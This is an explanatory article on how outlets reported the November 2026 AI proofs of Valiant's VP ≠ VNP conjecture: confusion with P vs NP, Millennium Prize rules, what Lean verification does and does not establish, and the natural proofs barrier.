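| miho, Root.cz (Czech) | Nov 25–27 | OpenAI and Anthropic submit proofs of the 47-year-old hypothesis VP ≠ VNP | submit | Text: "algebraic counterpart" |
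| 张, Science and Technology Daily (Chinese) | Nov 26 | Two AI companies publish proofs of the "VP≠VNP" problem on the same day | publish | Text: "algebraic version of P≠NP" |
| The News International (English) | Nov 28 | AI and P vs NP problem: Could one mathematical discovery change everything? | none | Headline, as the main subject |

These headlines came from searches and aren't a complete or random sample, so we can't use them to estimate what percentage of the coverage used a particular verb. The Root.cz item has no calendar date, but it dates from November 25 or later, because miho refers to a post from that day, Aaronson's *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026).

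Some of the coverage also reprints the same text. National Business Daily ran 张's headline on November 26 with only the opening paragraph, and the technology site TMTPost also ran only that paragraph. It contains the phrase "algebraic version of P≠NP" and the hope that the result will provide new ideas for cracking P vs NP. The full article explains that VP vs VNP is about arithmetic with polynomials, and it cites the Oxford researcher Varun Kanade, who says that P vs NP still needs new mathematical methods. The short versions omit both the explanation and Kanade's comment, though readers could still infer from the hope for new ideas that P vs NP was open.

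The headline and text differ most in Kowal's article. The headline says Claude cracked the problem, but Kowal writes that this will be an important achievement if the reasoning turns out to be correct, and that it isn't a full success yet because no mathematician has checked the proof. Claude did prove the conjecture, so the headline turned out to be right on this point. But on November 24, someone who read only the headline wouldn't have learned that the proof was still unchecked.

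Kowal also mentions only Claude, although his article appeared more than 18 hours after OpenAI had published its own proof. heise online had named both companies in its headline about four hours before Kowal's article. The table's other headlines from November 24 name only Claude, while those from the following days generally name both companies or neither.

### The ages of the two problems

Valiant presented his conjecture in a 1979 paper, *Completeness Classes in Algebra*. The symbols VP and VNP are more recent. Valiant called the polynomials in the two classes "p-computable" and "p-definable". The conjecture hasn't changed, so "47-year-old" is correct.

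It is not the only age in circulation, though. 新智元 covers enough history in one article to produce four:

| Year | What happened | Years before 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Kurt Gödel writes to John von Neumann about machines that search for proofs | 70 |
| 1971 | Stephen Cook publishes the paper that introduced P vs NP | 55 |
| 1979 | Valiant conjectures that VP ≠ VNP | 47 |
| 1983 | Walter Baur and Volker Strassen publish the last big improvement in lower bounds for general arithmetic circuits | 43 |

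Gödel's letter to von Neumann comes close to asking the P vs NP question. Gödel wrote that if a machine could find a proof of length n in about n or n² steps, mathematicians could leave their thinking about yes-or-no questions entirely to machines. Checking a proof is easy but finding one seems hard, and that contrast is central to P vs NP. 新智元 counts from the letter in a subheading about a "70-year" mystery. But computer scientists only learned of the letter in the 1980s, and the count usually starts from Cook's paper, *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures*, which makes the problem 55 years old. A report that AI had solved a "55-year-old problem" would therefore be about P vs NP, and it would be wrong.

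Some outlets gave rounder figures that fit both problems. heise online's teaser mentions a "decades-old problem" in theoretical computer science. 新智元 opens by announcing that a holy grail humanity has pursued for half a century is now one step closer. Both 47 and 55 years are roughly half a century, and only the words "one step closer" suggest that the grail is P vs NP, since Valiant's conjecture has now been proved.

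The 47 years are also just the time since Valiant asked the question. They don't measure how much work went into it and, as the last row of the table suggests, they don't imply steady progress.

### How readers could confuse the problems

In their headlines, CHIP and Life.ru reported that an AI had dealt with a 47-year-old mathematical problem, without mentioning "VP ≠ VNP" or Valiant. Life.ru identifies the problem in its summary as Valiant's hypothesis. Kowal also names it, but adds that people sometimes call it the algebraic counterpart of the famous P vs NP problem. Readers who have heard of only one of these two problems will probably remember that one.

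The phrase "algebraic version of P≠NP" has a similar weakness. It's accurate, but only the word "algebraic" distinguishes the result from P≠NP itself. In 新智元's Chinese headline, the qualifier is only three characters, 代数版 ("algebraic version"). Without them, the second half of the headline would read "P≠NP is proved". Naru News partly avoids this problem by writing "P ≠ NP for addition and multiplication", which gives readers a rough idea of the restriction.

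Aaronson describes Valiant's conjecture more carefully as "a central algebraic analogue" of P ≠ NP. Lenore Blum, Michael Shub and Stephen Smale introduced another analogue in 1989, about machines that calculate with exact real or complex numbers. One question is whether such a machine can quickly decide if a system of polynomial equations has a solution. The 2026 theorem is about Valiant's version.

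The analogy can also distort the explanation of VP vs VNP. Faisal writes that the conjecture is about whether an arithmetic circuit can efficiently compute every polynomial that can be "verified efficiently". That is the definition of NP with "problem" replaced by "polynomial", and it doesn't really describe VNP, where each polynomial can be written as an enormous sum whose individual terms are easy to compute. For example, the permanent can count the ways to give every worker a different job. A computer can quickly check that one given assignment works, but if someone says there are exactly a million, nobody knows of a short certificate that would generally let a computer check that number quickly.

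杨 has a better short description. He writes that, if the proofs are right, some polynomials are easy to describe but impossible to compute efficiently using only addition and multiplication. On Root.cz, miho gives much the same explanation but then slightly overstates the result, saying a proof would confirm that the difference between the determinant and the permanent is fundamental and doesn't just reflect our failure to find a better algorithm. The theorem shows this only for algorithms that add and multiply.

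The News International merged the two problems. Its article opens with a correct definition of P vs NP as a major unsolved question. But the line under the headline calls the same problem both one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems and "a nearly 50-year-old problem in ...", and the article repeats this and credits the problem to Leslie Valiant. Only P vs NP is a Millennium Prize Problem. The field, the age and the credit to Valiant fit VP vs VNP, which is 47 years old, whereas P vs NP is 55. The mix-up may have happened because the source called one problem a version of the other.

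Kowal and miho warn that the result doesn't settle P vs NP, and 杨 warns that it can't directly answer the question. 新智元 has the headline that is easiest to misread, but its article is the clearest on this point. The summary puts "P≠NP is still unsolved" right after the news of the two proofs, and the text compares VP vs VNP to the outer wall of a fortress, which has fallen while the inner door, marked P and NP, is still shut.

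### Four hours and the blink of an eye

新智元 writes that a barrier that had stood for 47 years fell to two AIs "in under four hours". This is the time between the two uploads, though a quick reader could take it for the time the models needed to find their proofs. Later in the article, 新智元 writes more clearly that the two breakthroughs came less than four hours apart.

The 47 years in that sentence run from 1979, when the question was posed, to Anthropic's proof, and the four hours run from Anthropic's proof to OpenAI's. OpenAI's proof therefore came 47 years and about four hours after the question.

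The four hours between the publications don't show how far apart the discoveries were. If OpenAI really had its result on November 6, that was more than two weeks before either company published anything. heise online's "almost simultaneous" fairly describes the two publications, but "race" suggests that the companies started together, and neither has said when it started.

Kowal's "blink of an eye" has even less support. He never says how long the model worked on the proof. His stated source is a post on X from alphaXiv, a site for discussing research papers, and the part he reproduces doesn't include a time either. AlphaXiv wrote that a Claude model "just found" the proof, which means the discovery was recent, not that it was fast.

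How long either model worked on VP vs VNP doesn't seem to be public. 新智元 says Claude and Levent Alpöge worked on the Riemann hypothesis from October 6 to November 16, or 41 days, compared with the 167 years since Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859. The 41 days measure work on a proof, but of a different problem, so they can't be used as a figure for VP vs VNP.

Even a published number of hours would need context. A company can run many copies of a model at once, so one day might mean a day of work by one copy or by a thousand. Readers would also need to know whether the number included the time the model spent translating everything into Lean after it found the argument.

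## How did the Millennium Prize enter the story?

The prize came up because P vs NP is one of the seven Millennium problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. VP vs VNP is not one of the seven, and there is no prize for the November proofs. Some reporters introduced VP vs VNP as the algebraic version of P vs NP and correctly added that P vs NP is a Millennium problem. At least one then treated the two as the same problem.

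### The list and the rules

The Clay Mathematics Institute announced the Millennium Prize Problems in Paris on May 24, 2000. According to the institute's *The Millennium Prize Problems*, its advisers looked for important classic questions that had resisted solution for many years. P vs NP was then 29 years old, and Valiant's conjecture was 21.

The table's middle column gives the institute's own labels as of November 23, 2026, the day of the VP ≠ VNP proofs. The labels come from *Millennium Prize Problems*, an entry in the online mathematics encyclopedia MathWorld.

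| Problem | Institute's label | State of the mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | Unsolved | Open |
| Hodge conjecture | Unsolved | Open |
| Navier–Stokes equations | Active | Solved as officially worded, September 2026 |
| P vs NP | Unsolved | Open |
| Poincaré conjecture | Solved | Proved in 2002–2003 |
| Riemann hypothesis | Active | Proved in November 2026 |
| Yang–Mills and the mass gap | Unsolved | First half proved in October 2026, mass gap open |

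Each Millennium Prize problem has an official description, and the one for P vs NP is Stephen Cook's *The P versus NP Problem* (2022). Cook defines P and NP using Turing machines, a 1936 mathematical model of a computer, and asks, "Does P = NP?" He mentions one algebraic analogue, about machines that do exact arithmetic on complex numbers, but only as a further question that interested Stephen Smale. He doesn't mention Valiant, VP or VNP.

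Cook also explains that a superpolynomial lower bound on the size of Boolean circuits for some NP-complete problem, one as hard as any in NP, would prove P ≠ NP. The November theorem is also a superpolynomial lower bound, but on arithmetic circuits for the permanent. Known bounds for Boolean circuits are much weaker, and the best Cook could report for any explicitly given function of n bits was about 4n.

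Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), only a complete solution to a problem "as it is defined in its official Problem description" is eligible, which excludes the November proofs. Another clause excludes papers that don't address or refer to the specific questions in the description, even if they deal with closely related ones. That clause seems to fit VP vs VNP, but it's a weaker argument for excluding the proofs because Anthropic's paper does refer to P vs NP, though only to say that the question remains open.

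The institute can award a prize for a solution only if:

- a qualifying outlet, normally a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute, has published it
- at least two years have passed since publication
- mathematicians around the world have generally accepted it
- it satisfactorily answers the questions in the official description

The Clay Mathematics Institute decides whether a solution meets the last two conditions. Under its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, it doesn't accept submissions. If it thinks a solution deserves detailed study, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including at least two experts in the field, and decides after hearing from them. For P vs NP, a proof that P = NP or that P ≠ NP would count.

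Uploading a paper to GitHub doesn't start the prize's two-year waiting period. Even if Anthropic had proved P ≠ NP on November 23, nobody could have received the prize before late 2028 unless the institute changed its rules, which it may do at its discretion.

There is no smaller award for partial progress on P vs NP either. The rules provide for a small prize only when a counterexample forces mathematicians to reformulate a problem, and that provision doesn't cover P vs NP.

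The November proofs could still lead to prize money indirectly. When judging a solution, the institute pays special attention to whether it depends crucially on insights that someone else published earlier, and it may include the earlier author in the award. If someone eventually proved P ≠ NP using techniques from the November papers, those papers' authors might have a claim to a share. This doesn't settle whether an AI model or a company could receive one.

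### One article and its shorter copies

In China, the connection to the Millennium problems spread through 张's article in Science and Technology Daily. In the opening paragraph, 张 presents the news as further progress in AI mathematics after the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. 张 then reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, "the algebraic version of P≠NP", and expresses hope that the results will offer new ideas for cracking P vs NP, one of the seven Millennium problems.

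On November 26, National Business Daily published this paragraph as a news brief at 07:58 Beijing time, and TMTPost did the same at 08:10. Both briefs credit Science and Technology Daily and keep its wording. ScienceNet, a Chinese science news site, posted the full article at 09:39.

The next paragraph of the full article calls P vs NP one of the most famous unsolved problems in computer science and explains the problem. The briefs don't include the word "unsolved" or the explanation of VP vs VNP that follows in the article, so someone who read only a brief would learn that VP ≠ VNP is a version of P ≠ NP, but not how the two differ.

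The briefs leave out both Varun Kanade's comment that P vs NP still needs new methods and 张's warning that no mathematician had yet checked the full proof by hand.

The hope also becomes more modest further down. In the opening paragraph, the results may provide "new ideas" for *cracking* P vs NP, but two paragraphs later they provide "new research tools" for *exploring* it. The briefs kept the stronger wording from the opening paragraph.

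Each sentence in the briefs is defensible, but together they can easily mislead. A reader learns that AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, which many would know as a Millennium problem, then that AI has proved a version of P ≠ NP, and then that P vs NP is a Millennium problem. The reader would naturally conclude that a second Millennium problem had been solved, and only the hope for new ideas contradicts this.

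Neither the full article nor the briefs mention a million dollars. Their Chinese term, 千禧年数学难题, means "Millennium mathematical problems" and doesn't contain the word "prize". They refer to the list to show how important P vs NP is.

### Two problems in one sentence

The News International conflated P vs NP with VP vs VNP in the third sentence of its November 28 article. The table separates the article's opening statements.

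| Statement | P vs NP | VP vs VNP |
|---|---|---|
| It is a major unsolved question | True | False since November 23 |
| It asks whether problems with quickly checkable solutions are also quickly solvable | True | False; it concerns the cost of computing polynomials |
| It is a Millennium Prize Problem | True | False |
| It is nearly 50 years old and belongs to algebraic complexity theory | False; it is 55 and concerns ordinary computation | True |
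| Leslie Valiant posed it in 1979 | False | True |
| There are rumors that AI might solve it | Possibly true | Out of date; two proofs were public |
| OpenAI and Anthropic published papers on it on November 23 | False | True |

The third sentence would have been correct if it had described P vs NP as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems and VP vs VNP as an algebraic counterpart that Valiant posed in 1979.

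The News International correctly reports that the two companies claim to have proved "VP does not equal VNP", also known as Valiant's Conjecture. But the article has just wrongly told readers that Valiant posed P vs NP, so they would reasonably assume that "Valiant's Conjecture" is another name for P vs NP and that both companies claim to have settled it. The article never explains what VP and VNP are. Its next section explains P and NP, and that explanation is mostly fine, with sorting a list as an example of a problem in P.

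The rest of the article is even further from the news. It discusses what would happen, including to encryption, if P turned out to *equal* NP, which neither company had claimed. Someone who had mistaken the proofs for proofs of P ≠ NP should have expected an explanation of why these things would *not* happen.

The News International also reports that upload timestamps put Anthropic's paper about six hours ahead of OpenAI's. 新智元 gives times that are 3 hours and 47 minutes apart, and 张 also puts the gap at about four hours. Time zones could explain the discrepancy only if someone read the two timestamps in different zones. The six-hour figure may also come from different timestamps. GitHub can show both when someone created a change and when it became part of the public repository, and 新智元 gives the latter. The News International doesn't specify which timestamps it used, so four hours is the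 better figure.

### The other prize problems of 2026

By the time the VP ≠ VNP proofs came out, AI had been solving Millennium problems, or parts of them, for eleven weeks:

- On September 8, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", as reported in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.
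- On October 26, OpenAI released a construction of quantum Yang–Mills theory in four dimensions, which is the first half of the Yang–Mills problem. The second half, a proof that the theory has a "mass gap", is still open.
- On November 20, Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude, and the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library verified it the next day, according to MathWorld.

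Headlines often led with the prize. Quanta's did, and so did Scott's (2026) in the Foreign Policy Journal, *Anthropic's Claude AI Credited With Cracking A 166-Year-Old Mathematical Prize Problem*, whose full title ends with "Worth $1 Million". (The hypothesis was 167 years old.) Euronews published *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) on November 23, about five and a half hours before Anthropic uploaded its proof of VP ≠ VNP.

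The next day's headlines about a "47-year-old problem" followed a similar pattern, with an AI, a verb such as "cracked" and the problem's age. They left out the prize, but readers who remembered the Riemann coverage could have assumed it applied here too. This is a guess, but at least two outlets explicitly made the connection to the Riemann hypothesis. 张 opened with it, and 新智元 put it in the headline.

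Even specialists had been using the Millennium problems as a measure of AI's progress. In *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations* (Gasarch, 2026), Bill Gasarch recounts telling Fortnow on September 1 that he would write about AI and mathematics once AI solved a Millennium problem. Fortnow thought that might take a while, but it took a week.

People had also confused a prize problem with a related result before. On August 12, Scientific American responded to the confusion with Howlett's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*. Claude had made significant progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, but hadn't proved the hypothesis itself. Claude and Alpöge proved it three months later. Anyone who followed both stories might have expected a solution to P vs NP to follow the one to VP vs VNP, although what happened in number theory is very little evidence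 about complexity theory.

The Navier–Stokes result, like VP ≠ VNP, raises the question of what the official description covers. OpenAI's solution relies on an external force acting on the fluid. The official description allows this, but many experts had been thinking of the problem without it. Scientific American therefore reported that the problem "as written" is solved, while some mathematicians may see the force as a loophole. The official description of P vs NP, by contrast, doesn't cover VP ≠ VNP, a theorem that complexity theorists had wanted for 47 years.

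None of the 2026 results has earned a prize yet. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), published on September 11, called the Navier-Stokes problem "apparently" settled and the institute's own process "deliberately unhurried". Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and the institute didn't announce the award until 2010. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) recounts that Perelman declined it, objecting that Richard Hamilton, whose work he had built on, wasn't included.

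It is also unclear who would receive the prize for the Riemann hypothesis. Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, told the BBC that the rules predate AI and that a decision is pending, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a page of news summaries. The rules let the institute pay one person or divide the money among several "solvers of a Problem or their heirs", wording that doesn't fit Claude well. *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on December 4, acknowledges that the institute wrote the rules when computers and formal verification played a much smaller role, but maintains that the principles behind them are still valid. It doesn't name a recipient, and it says that reaching a rigorous human understanding of the Riemann proof would be arduous.

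For Navier–Stokes, the institute may not have to choose, because OpenAI has said it won't seek the money. Gasarch suggests that when AI solves a prize problem, the prize should perhaps go to whoever can explain the proof to the committee.

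## Were reporters right to say the proofs still awaited checking?

When the first reports came out on November 24, no mathematician had checked Anthropic's proof, and the outlets that said so were repeating what Anthropic itself had published. But software had already checked every step. Some reports left this out, and others mentioned it but still treated the result as unconfirmed.

### Where the caveat came from

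The caveat comes from the README, the introductory file in Anthropic's repository. According to Faisal, Anthropic wrote there that no human mathematician had checked the proof, and that no machine checks whether the formal statement means what the paper claims. That question was "judged only by AI readers", in the words Faisal quotes from the repository.

Anthropic was writing about its own proof. 自由時報 mentions that OpenAI had published a second proof, also with a formal version, but doesn't report a similar caveat from OpenAI.

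The table shows what seven outlets wrote about checks by people and by software.

| Source | Date | Checks by people | Checks by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faisal | Nov 24 | No human has checked it; the result "remains unconfirmed" | Lean verifies the internal steps, and a second checker repeats the work |
| Life.ru | Nov 24 | Mathematicians have yet to check it | Passed, including with an independently developed kernel |
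| 自由時報 | Nov 24 | Awaits academic verification | Passed, with two different kernels |
| 新智元 | Nov 25 | No mathematician has checked it | All 73,000 lines passed |
| Naru News | Nov 25 | No human mathematician has checked it | Mentions Lean as software that checks proofs |
| 杨 | Nov 25 | "If" the proofs are confirmed | Not mentioned |
| 张 | Nov 26 | No mathematician has fully checked it by hand | Lean code allows a computer to check the reasoning |

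These wordings differ in meaning. "No human has checked it" describes what had happened by a certain date. "Yet to check" states the same fact but suggests that the result is unfinished until someone checks it. "If confirmed" leaves open whether the theorem is true, and 杨 tells readers nothing else about checking.

The outlets also had different amounts of information. Life.ru and 自由時報 published four to five hours before Fortnow's post on Computational Complexity, where he called Anthropic's proof "Lean-verified" in the first sentence. 杨's article came out almost 18 hours after it.

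### What the software checked

A Lean user writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language. Lean breaks the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. In ordinary papers, authors often skip steps by writing that a case is similar to the previous one or that a bound is easy to see, but Lean doesn't accept a proof until someone supplies the missing steps.

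Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, explains what to ask when someone claims that Lean has checked a proof, particularly if an AI wrote the code. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists Buzzard's four questions:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
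3. Does it prove the stated theorem?
4. Does it rely on a bug in Lean's kernel?

Anthropic's automatic checks dealt with the last three. The code compiled, but a proof that compiles can still be incomplete, because Lean's "sorry" keyword lets an author leave a gap to fill in later. 新智元 reports that Lean verified every step and that the proof doesn't skip any.

A bug in the kernel could make it accept a false statement. Lean has had such bugs, and Xena links to an account of one from August 2026. The second kernel mentioned in the Life.ru and 自由時報 reports reduces this risk, because both kernels would have to accept a false step, and they are unlikely to have the same bug.

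The code is public, so anyone can rerun the check instead of taking Anthropic's word for it. For very large proofs, this takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the 13 million lines of code used up his computer's memory, and he could compile them only on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Anthropic's VP ≠ VNP proof is less than 1% as long.

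### What a person still has to read

Lean can't check whether a formal statement says what its author meant. In Xena, Buzzard shows this with two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. They state that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean accepts this as a statement, but it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

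This mistake would be noticed quickly, since nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous, because the theorem can still be proved. Faisal's summary of Anthropic's result contains an example. He writes that a circuit for the permanent of an m×m matrix needs more than m raised to the power c × (log m)^(1/3) operations, "for some constant c". A human reader will assume that c is positive, but the wording also allows c to be 0. A Lean statement with the same omission could be proved just by showing that circuits for large permanents need more than one operation.

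So a person has to read the formal statement and every definition it depends on. For VP ≠ VNP, the main ones are circuit, size, degree, VP and VNP. The mistakes in the table are invented examples of what a reader should look for.

| Definition | Invented mistake | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | Allows no constants except 0 and 1 | The theorem doesn't cover circuits that use other constants |
| Size | Counts an intermediate result again every time the circuit reuses it | The theorem only covers formulas written out in full |
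| Degree | Limits the degree in VNP but not in VP | VP and VNP differ for a trivial reason |
| VP | Allows only circuits of size up to a constant times n² | The lower bound of about n² log n from 1983 is already enough |
| VNP | Allows sums of any polynomials, not just those in VP | VNP includes polynomials already known to need huge circuits |

The mistake about size would be easy to make. The circuit for (x + y)^8 has size 4, but counting the input to each squaring twice would give 15, the same size as for multiplying eight copies of (x + y).

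The mistake about degree would be the most embarrassing. If VNP limited degree but VP didn't, starting with x and squaring n times would give a family in VP but not in VNP. That would prove VP ≠ VNP in one line, without using the permanent.

Readers can avoid several of these mistakes by reading the statement of the lower bound for the permanent. It involves circuits, their size and the permanent, but not VP or VNP. Except in characteristic 2, a reader who is satisfied with this statement can derive VP ≠ VNP from it by hand, since Ryser's formula puts the permanent in VNP.

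This is probably much less reading than some other recent theorems require. Xena mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code, and a formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups that depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions for the classification. Fortnow needed only two short paragraphs on the blog Computational Complexity to define circuits, VP and VNP in words. The Lean versions are surely longer, but the concepts are simple.

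It also helps that the theorem is about arithmetic circuits. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow explains why theorems about ordinary complexity classes are hard to formalize. His example is a classic proof about algorithms that use random bits. Claude had little trouble putting the probability argument into Lean. The hard part was showing that a Turing machine can compare strings of bits and combine the results with OR in polynomial time, a step so obvious that Fortnow hadn't mentioned it when he presented the proof in 2025. An arithmetic circuit is just a list of additions and multiplications, so defining one doesn't require describing how a machine works.

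There was still good reason to ask whether the formal statement was the right one. In October, OpenAI had released hundreds of mathematics papers at once. According to Xena, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and for about 38 of them (13%), the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything, but someone who read only that a paper "came with Lean" could easily have assumed so. On the other hand, the three papers OpenAI had to retract because of a sign error had no Lean code.

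### Two sets of definitions

The second proof makes a serious mistake in the theorem's statement less likely. OpenAI's model wrote its own formal proof, and if both companies also wrote their own definitions, an error that made one theorem trivial would probably not appear in the other.

The two proofs aren't completely independent, though. Both models presumably learned the definitions from the same textbooks and papers, and 张 reports that the proofs share some ideas. Neither proof supports claims that only the other covers. For example, a proof that reaches an exponent of only 5/4 doesn't support Anthropic's exponent of 4/3.

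Still, a second company's proof is a better safeguard than asking the same model to check its own work. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) describes an earlier case. On October 26, both companies announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old conjecture about how slow algorithms for certain NP problems have to be. Anthropic wrote in its paper that "other instances of the same models" had reviewed the Lean proof. If a model misunderstands a definition, a copy may well misunderstand it the same way. Novaknown also reports that OpenAI's Lean proof covered a weaker theorem than the one OpenAI announced, so a second company's proof is no guarantee either.

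AI models can still help people check proofs. On November 20, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, a human author. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours.

Lean could also help compare the two VP ≠ VNP proofs. Anthropic's lower bound is larger than OpenAI's, so anyone with both sets of files could try to derive OpenAI's formal theorem from Anthropic's. The derivation should be fairly short if the definitions agree, but it will probably fail at any definition that is wrong in a way that matters.

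### When the paper and the code differ

A separate dispute is about the written proofs, which run to 70 pages for Anthropic's and 30 for OpenAI's. People will read and cite these proofs, but Lean checked only the code.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that an AI can turn a wrong written proof into a correct Lean proof of the same theorem. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The faulty proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1, but the polynomial is 1 there. ChatGPT returned a Lean proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it.

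Bastounis and colleagues found subtler differences between OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof from September and the Lean version. One estimate in the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four additional derivatives of another function, while the corresponding Lean results need five. Another estimate, about pressure, has an extra quantity in the Lean version and is proved there by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong, but they say it needs the same peer review as any other.

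They also argue that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given computer program will ever stop. No program can solve the halting problem in every case, but people can often tell whether a particular program will stop. Similarly, they can compare one page of definitions with its Lean version. The argument rules out a perfect automatic translator, but it isn't a reason to doubt any particular theorem.

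*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* is from October and doesn't discuss VP ≠ VNP, but the Lean files for OpenAI's proof of VP ≠ VNP have a similar gap, since they leave out the result about approximating circuits. Reporters were fully justified in warning that this part of the paper still awaited checking, but the shorter reports applied the same warning to everything.

Gasarch had raised the general problem in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), on the Computational Complexity blog. He worried that people or AIs might code a theorem incorrectly, so that Lean would verify something other than what they intended. He wasn't worried about bugs in Lean, and his impression was that it has a good track record, but he wrote that "we are in uncharted territory here". He predicted that humans would eventually read the proofs, fix them where necessary and write clearer versions,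 but that this would take time. *FaithSieve* (2026), a paper about using Lean to grade written proofs step by step, likewise says that a Lean proof is good evidence only if its statement faithfully expresses the original claim.

Aaronson was much less patient. On November 24 he wrote that Lean had certified the new proofs to a level well beyond what mathematicians normally require of a journal article. He predicted that people would seize on trivial things, such as unused Lean code or small deviations from the written version, to declare the proofs fallacious. He added that he would be happy to hear about real technical issues from experts.

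Aaronson's comparison with journals holds for the individual steps of a proof, but not for the statement being proved. Referees rarely check every line of a 70-page paper, and they do miss errors. But referees in complexity theory would notice immediately if a paper defined VP without a limit on degree, whereas Lean would accept the definition.

His view is also compatible with that of Bastounis and colleagues. If a lemma in one of the papers turned out to be wrong, VP ≠ VNP would still be a theorem, since the formal proof doesn't depend on the written one. But the error would affect anyone who wanted to use that lemma for another result, so they should check whether the Lean files contain it in the same form.

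### The days after publication

Outside checks of the Riemann hypothesis proof had gone much faster. Torres reports that the Lean community certified its roughly 17 million lines of code within a day. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already had a formal statement of the hypothesis, so the proof could be checked against a statement that Anthropic hadn't written. There was apparently no such statement for VP ≠ VNP, since Anthropic needed AI readers to judge whether the one in its proof was right.

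In another respect, VP ≠ VNP is easier to check than the Riemann hypothesis, because its proofs, at 70 and 30 pages, are short enough for specialists to read. Alpöge published no readable paper on the Riemann proof and explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

The checking hadn't finished by November 26, the date of 张's article. The article includes comments that Tom Gur of Cambridge, Varun Kanade of Oxford and Ben Livshits of Imperial College London made to New Scientist. In those comments, they discuss how far the methods reach and what AI can now do, and they don't dispute the proof. Neither Fortnow nor Aaronson reported an error.

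The caveat was thus still accurate two days later if it referred to checking by human readers. Whether it misled anyone depends on what each report said alongside it. 自由時報 handled it well in the body of its article. A subheading says that computer verification has passed, and the text then gives the remaining task, confirming that the formal statement fully matches Valiant's conjecture. The headline, however, mentions only that academics have yet to verify the proof. Life.ru's summary and text differ in the same way. Life.ru also still called the Riemann result a "possible" proof three days after the Lean community had certified it, while 自由時報 reported the certification.

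Faisal describes the checks in more detail than either of them, but his conclusion is too strong. He writes that the result remains unconfirmed until independent mathematicians examine both the argument and its formalization. To establish that the theorem is true, they only need to examine the formal statement and its definitions, because Lean has already checked the argument. They will still need to read the argument to understand it and to find any mistakes in the written version.

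杨's article has the most misleading wording. It says "if confirmed" and doesn't mention Lean, which makes the two proofs sound like new manuscripts that nobody has looked at yet. The article could have fixed this with one more sentence saying that software had verified every step and that people still had to compare the formal statement with Valiant's conjecture.

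## Is the result progress towards P vs NP?

VP ≠ VNP is progress towards P vs NP only in a loose sense. The theorem doesn't rule out P = NP, and is only weak evidence against it. Its methods might help with the bigger problem, but so far nobody has shown how to adapt them.

Complexity theorists call the result a step. Aaronson (2026) calls the theorem "a step toward proving P ≠ NP" in *Every call*, an invented phone conversation with the writer of a financial newsletter, but he doesn't say what the next step would be. Fortnow writes on the blog Computational Complexity that researchers had long considered it a major step toward proving lower bounds, but that it gives them no technique for handling "the full power of computation".

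### The natural proofs barrier

Complexity theorists have proved theorems, called barriers, showing that several families of methods can't settle P vs NP. A method that gets around a barrier in the arithmetic setting is at least worth studying.

Many lower bounds rely on a property that simple computations can't have. For example, if every term of a polynomial multiplies one x by one y, its coefficients can be written in a table with a row for each x and a column for each y. The table's rank is the number of rows left after discarding, one at a time, any row that is a combination of the others. The product (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂) gives a table with four 1s, which has rank 1 because its rows are identical. A sum of r such products has rank at most r. The table for x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + x₁₀₀y₁₀₀ has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so its rank is 100, and the polynomial can't be written as a sum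 of fewer than 100 such products.

A computer can quickly calculate the rank of a table, and almost every randomly filled table has the highest possible rank. In 1994, Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich called a proof "natural" if it relies on a property that, like high rank, is quick to check and usually holds for random examples. They showed that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no natural proof can establish that an NP problem needs large Boolean circuits.

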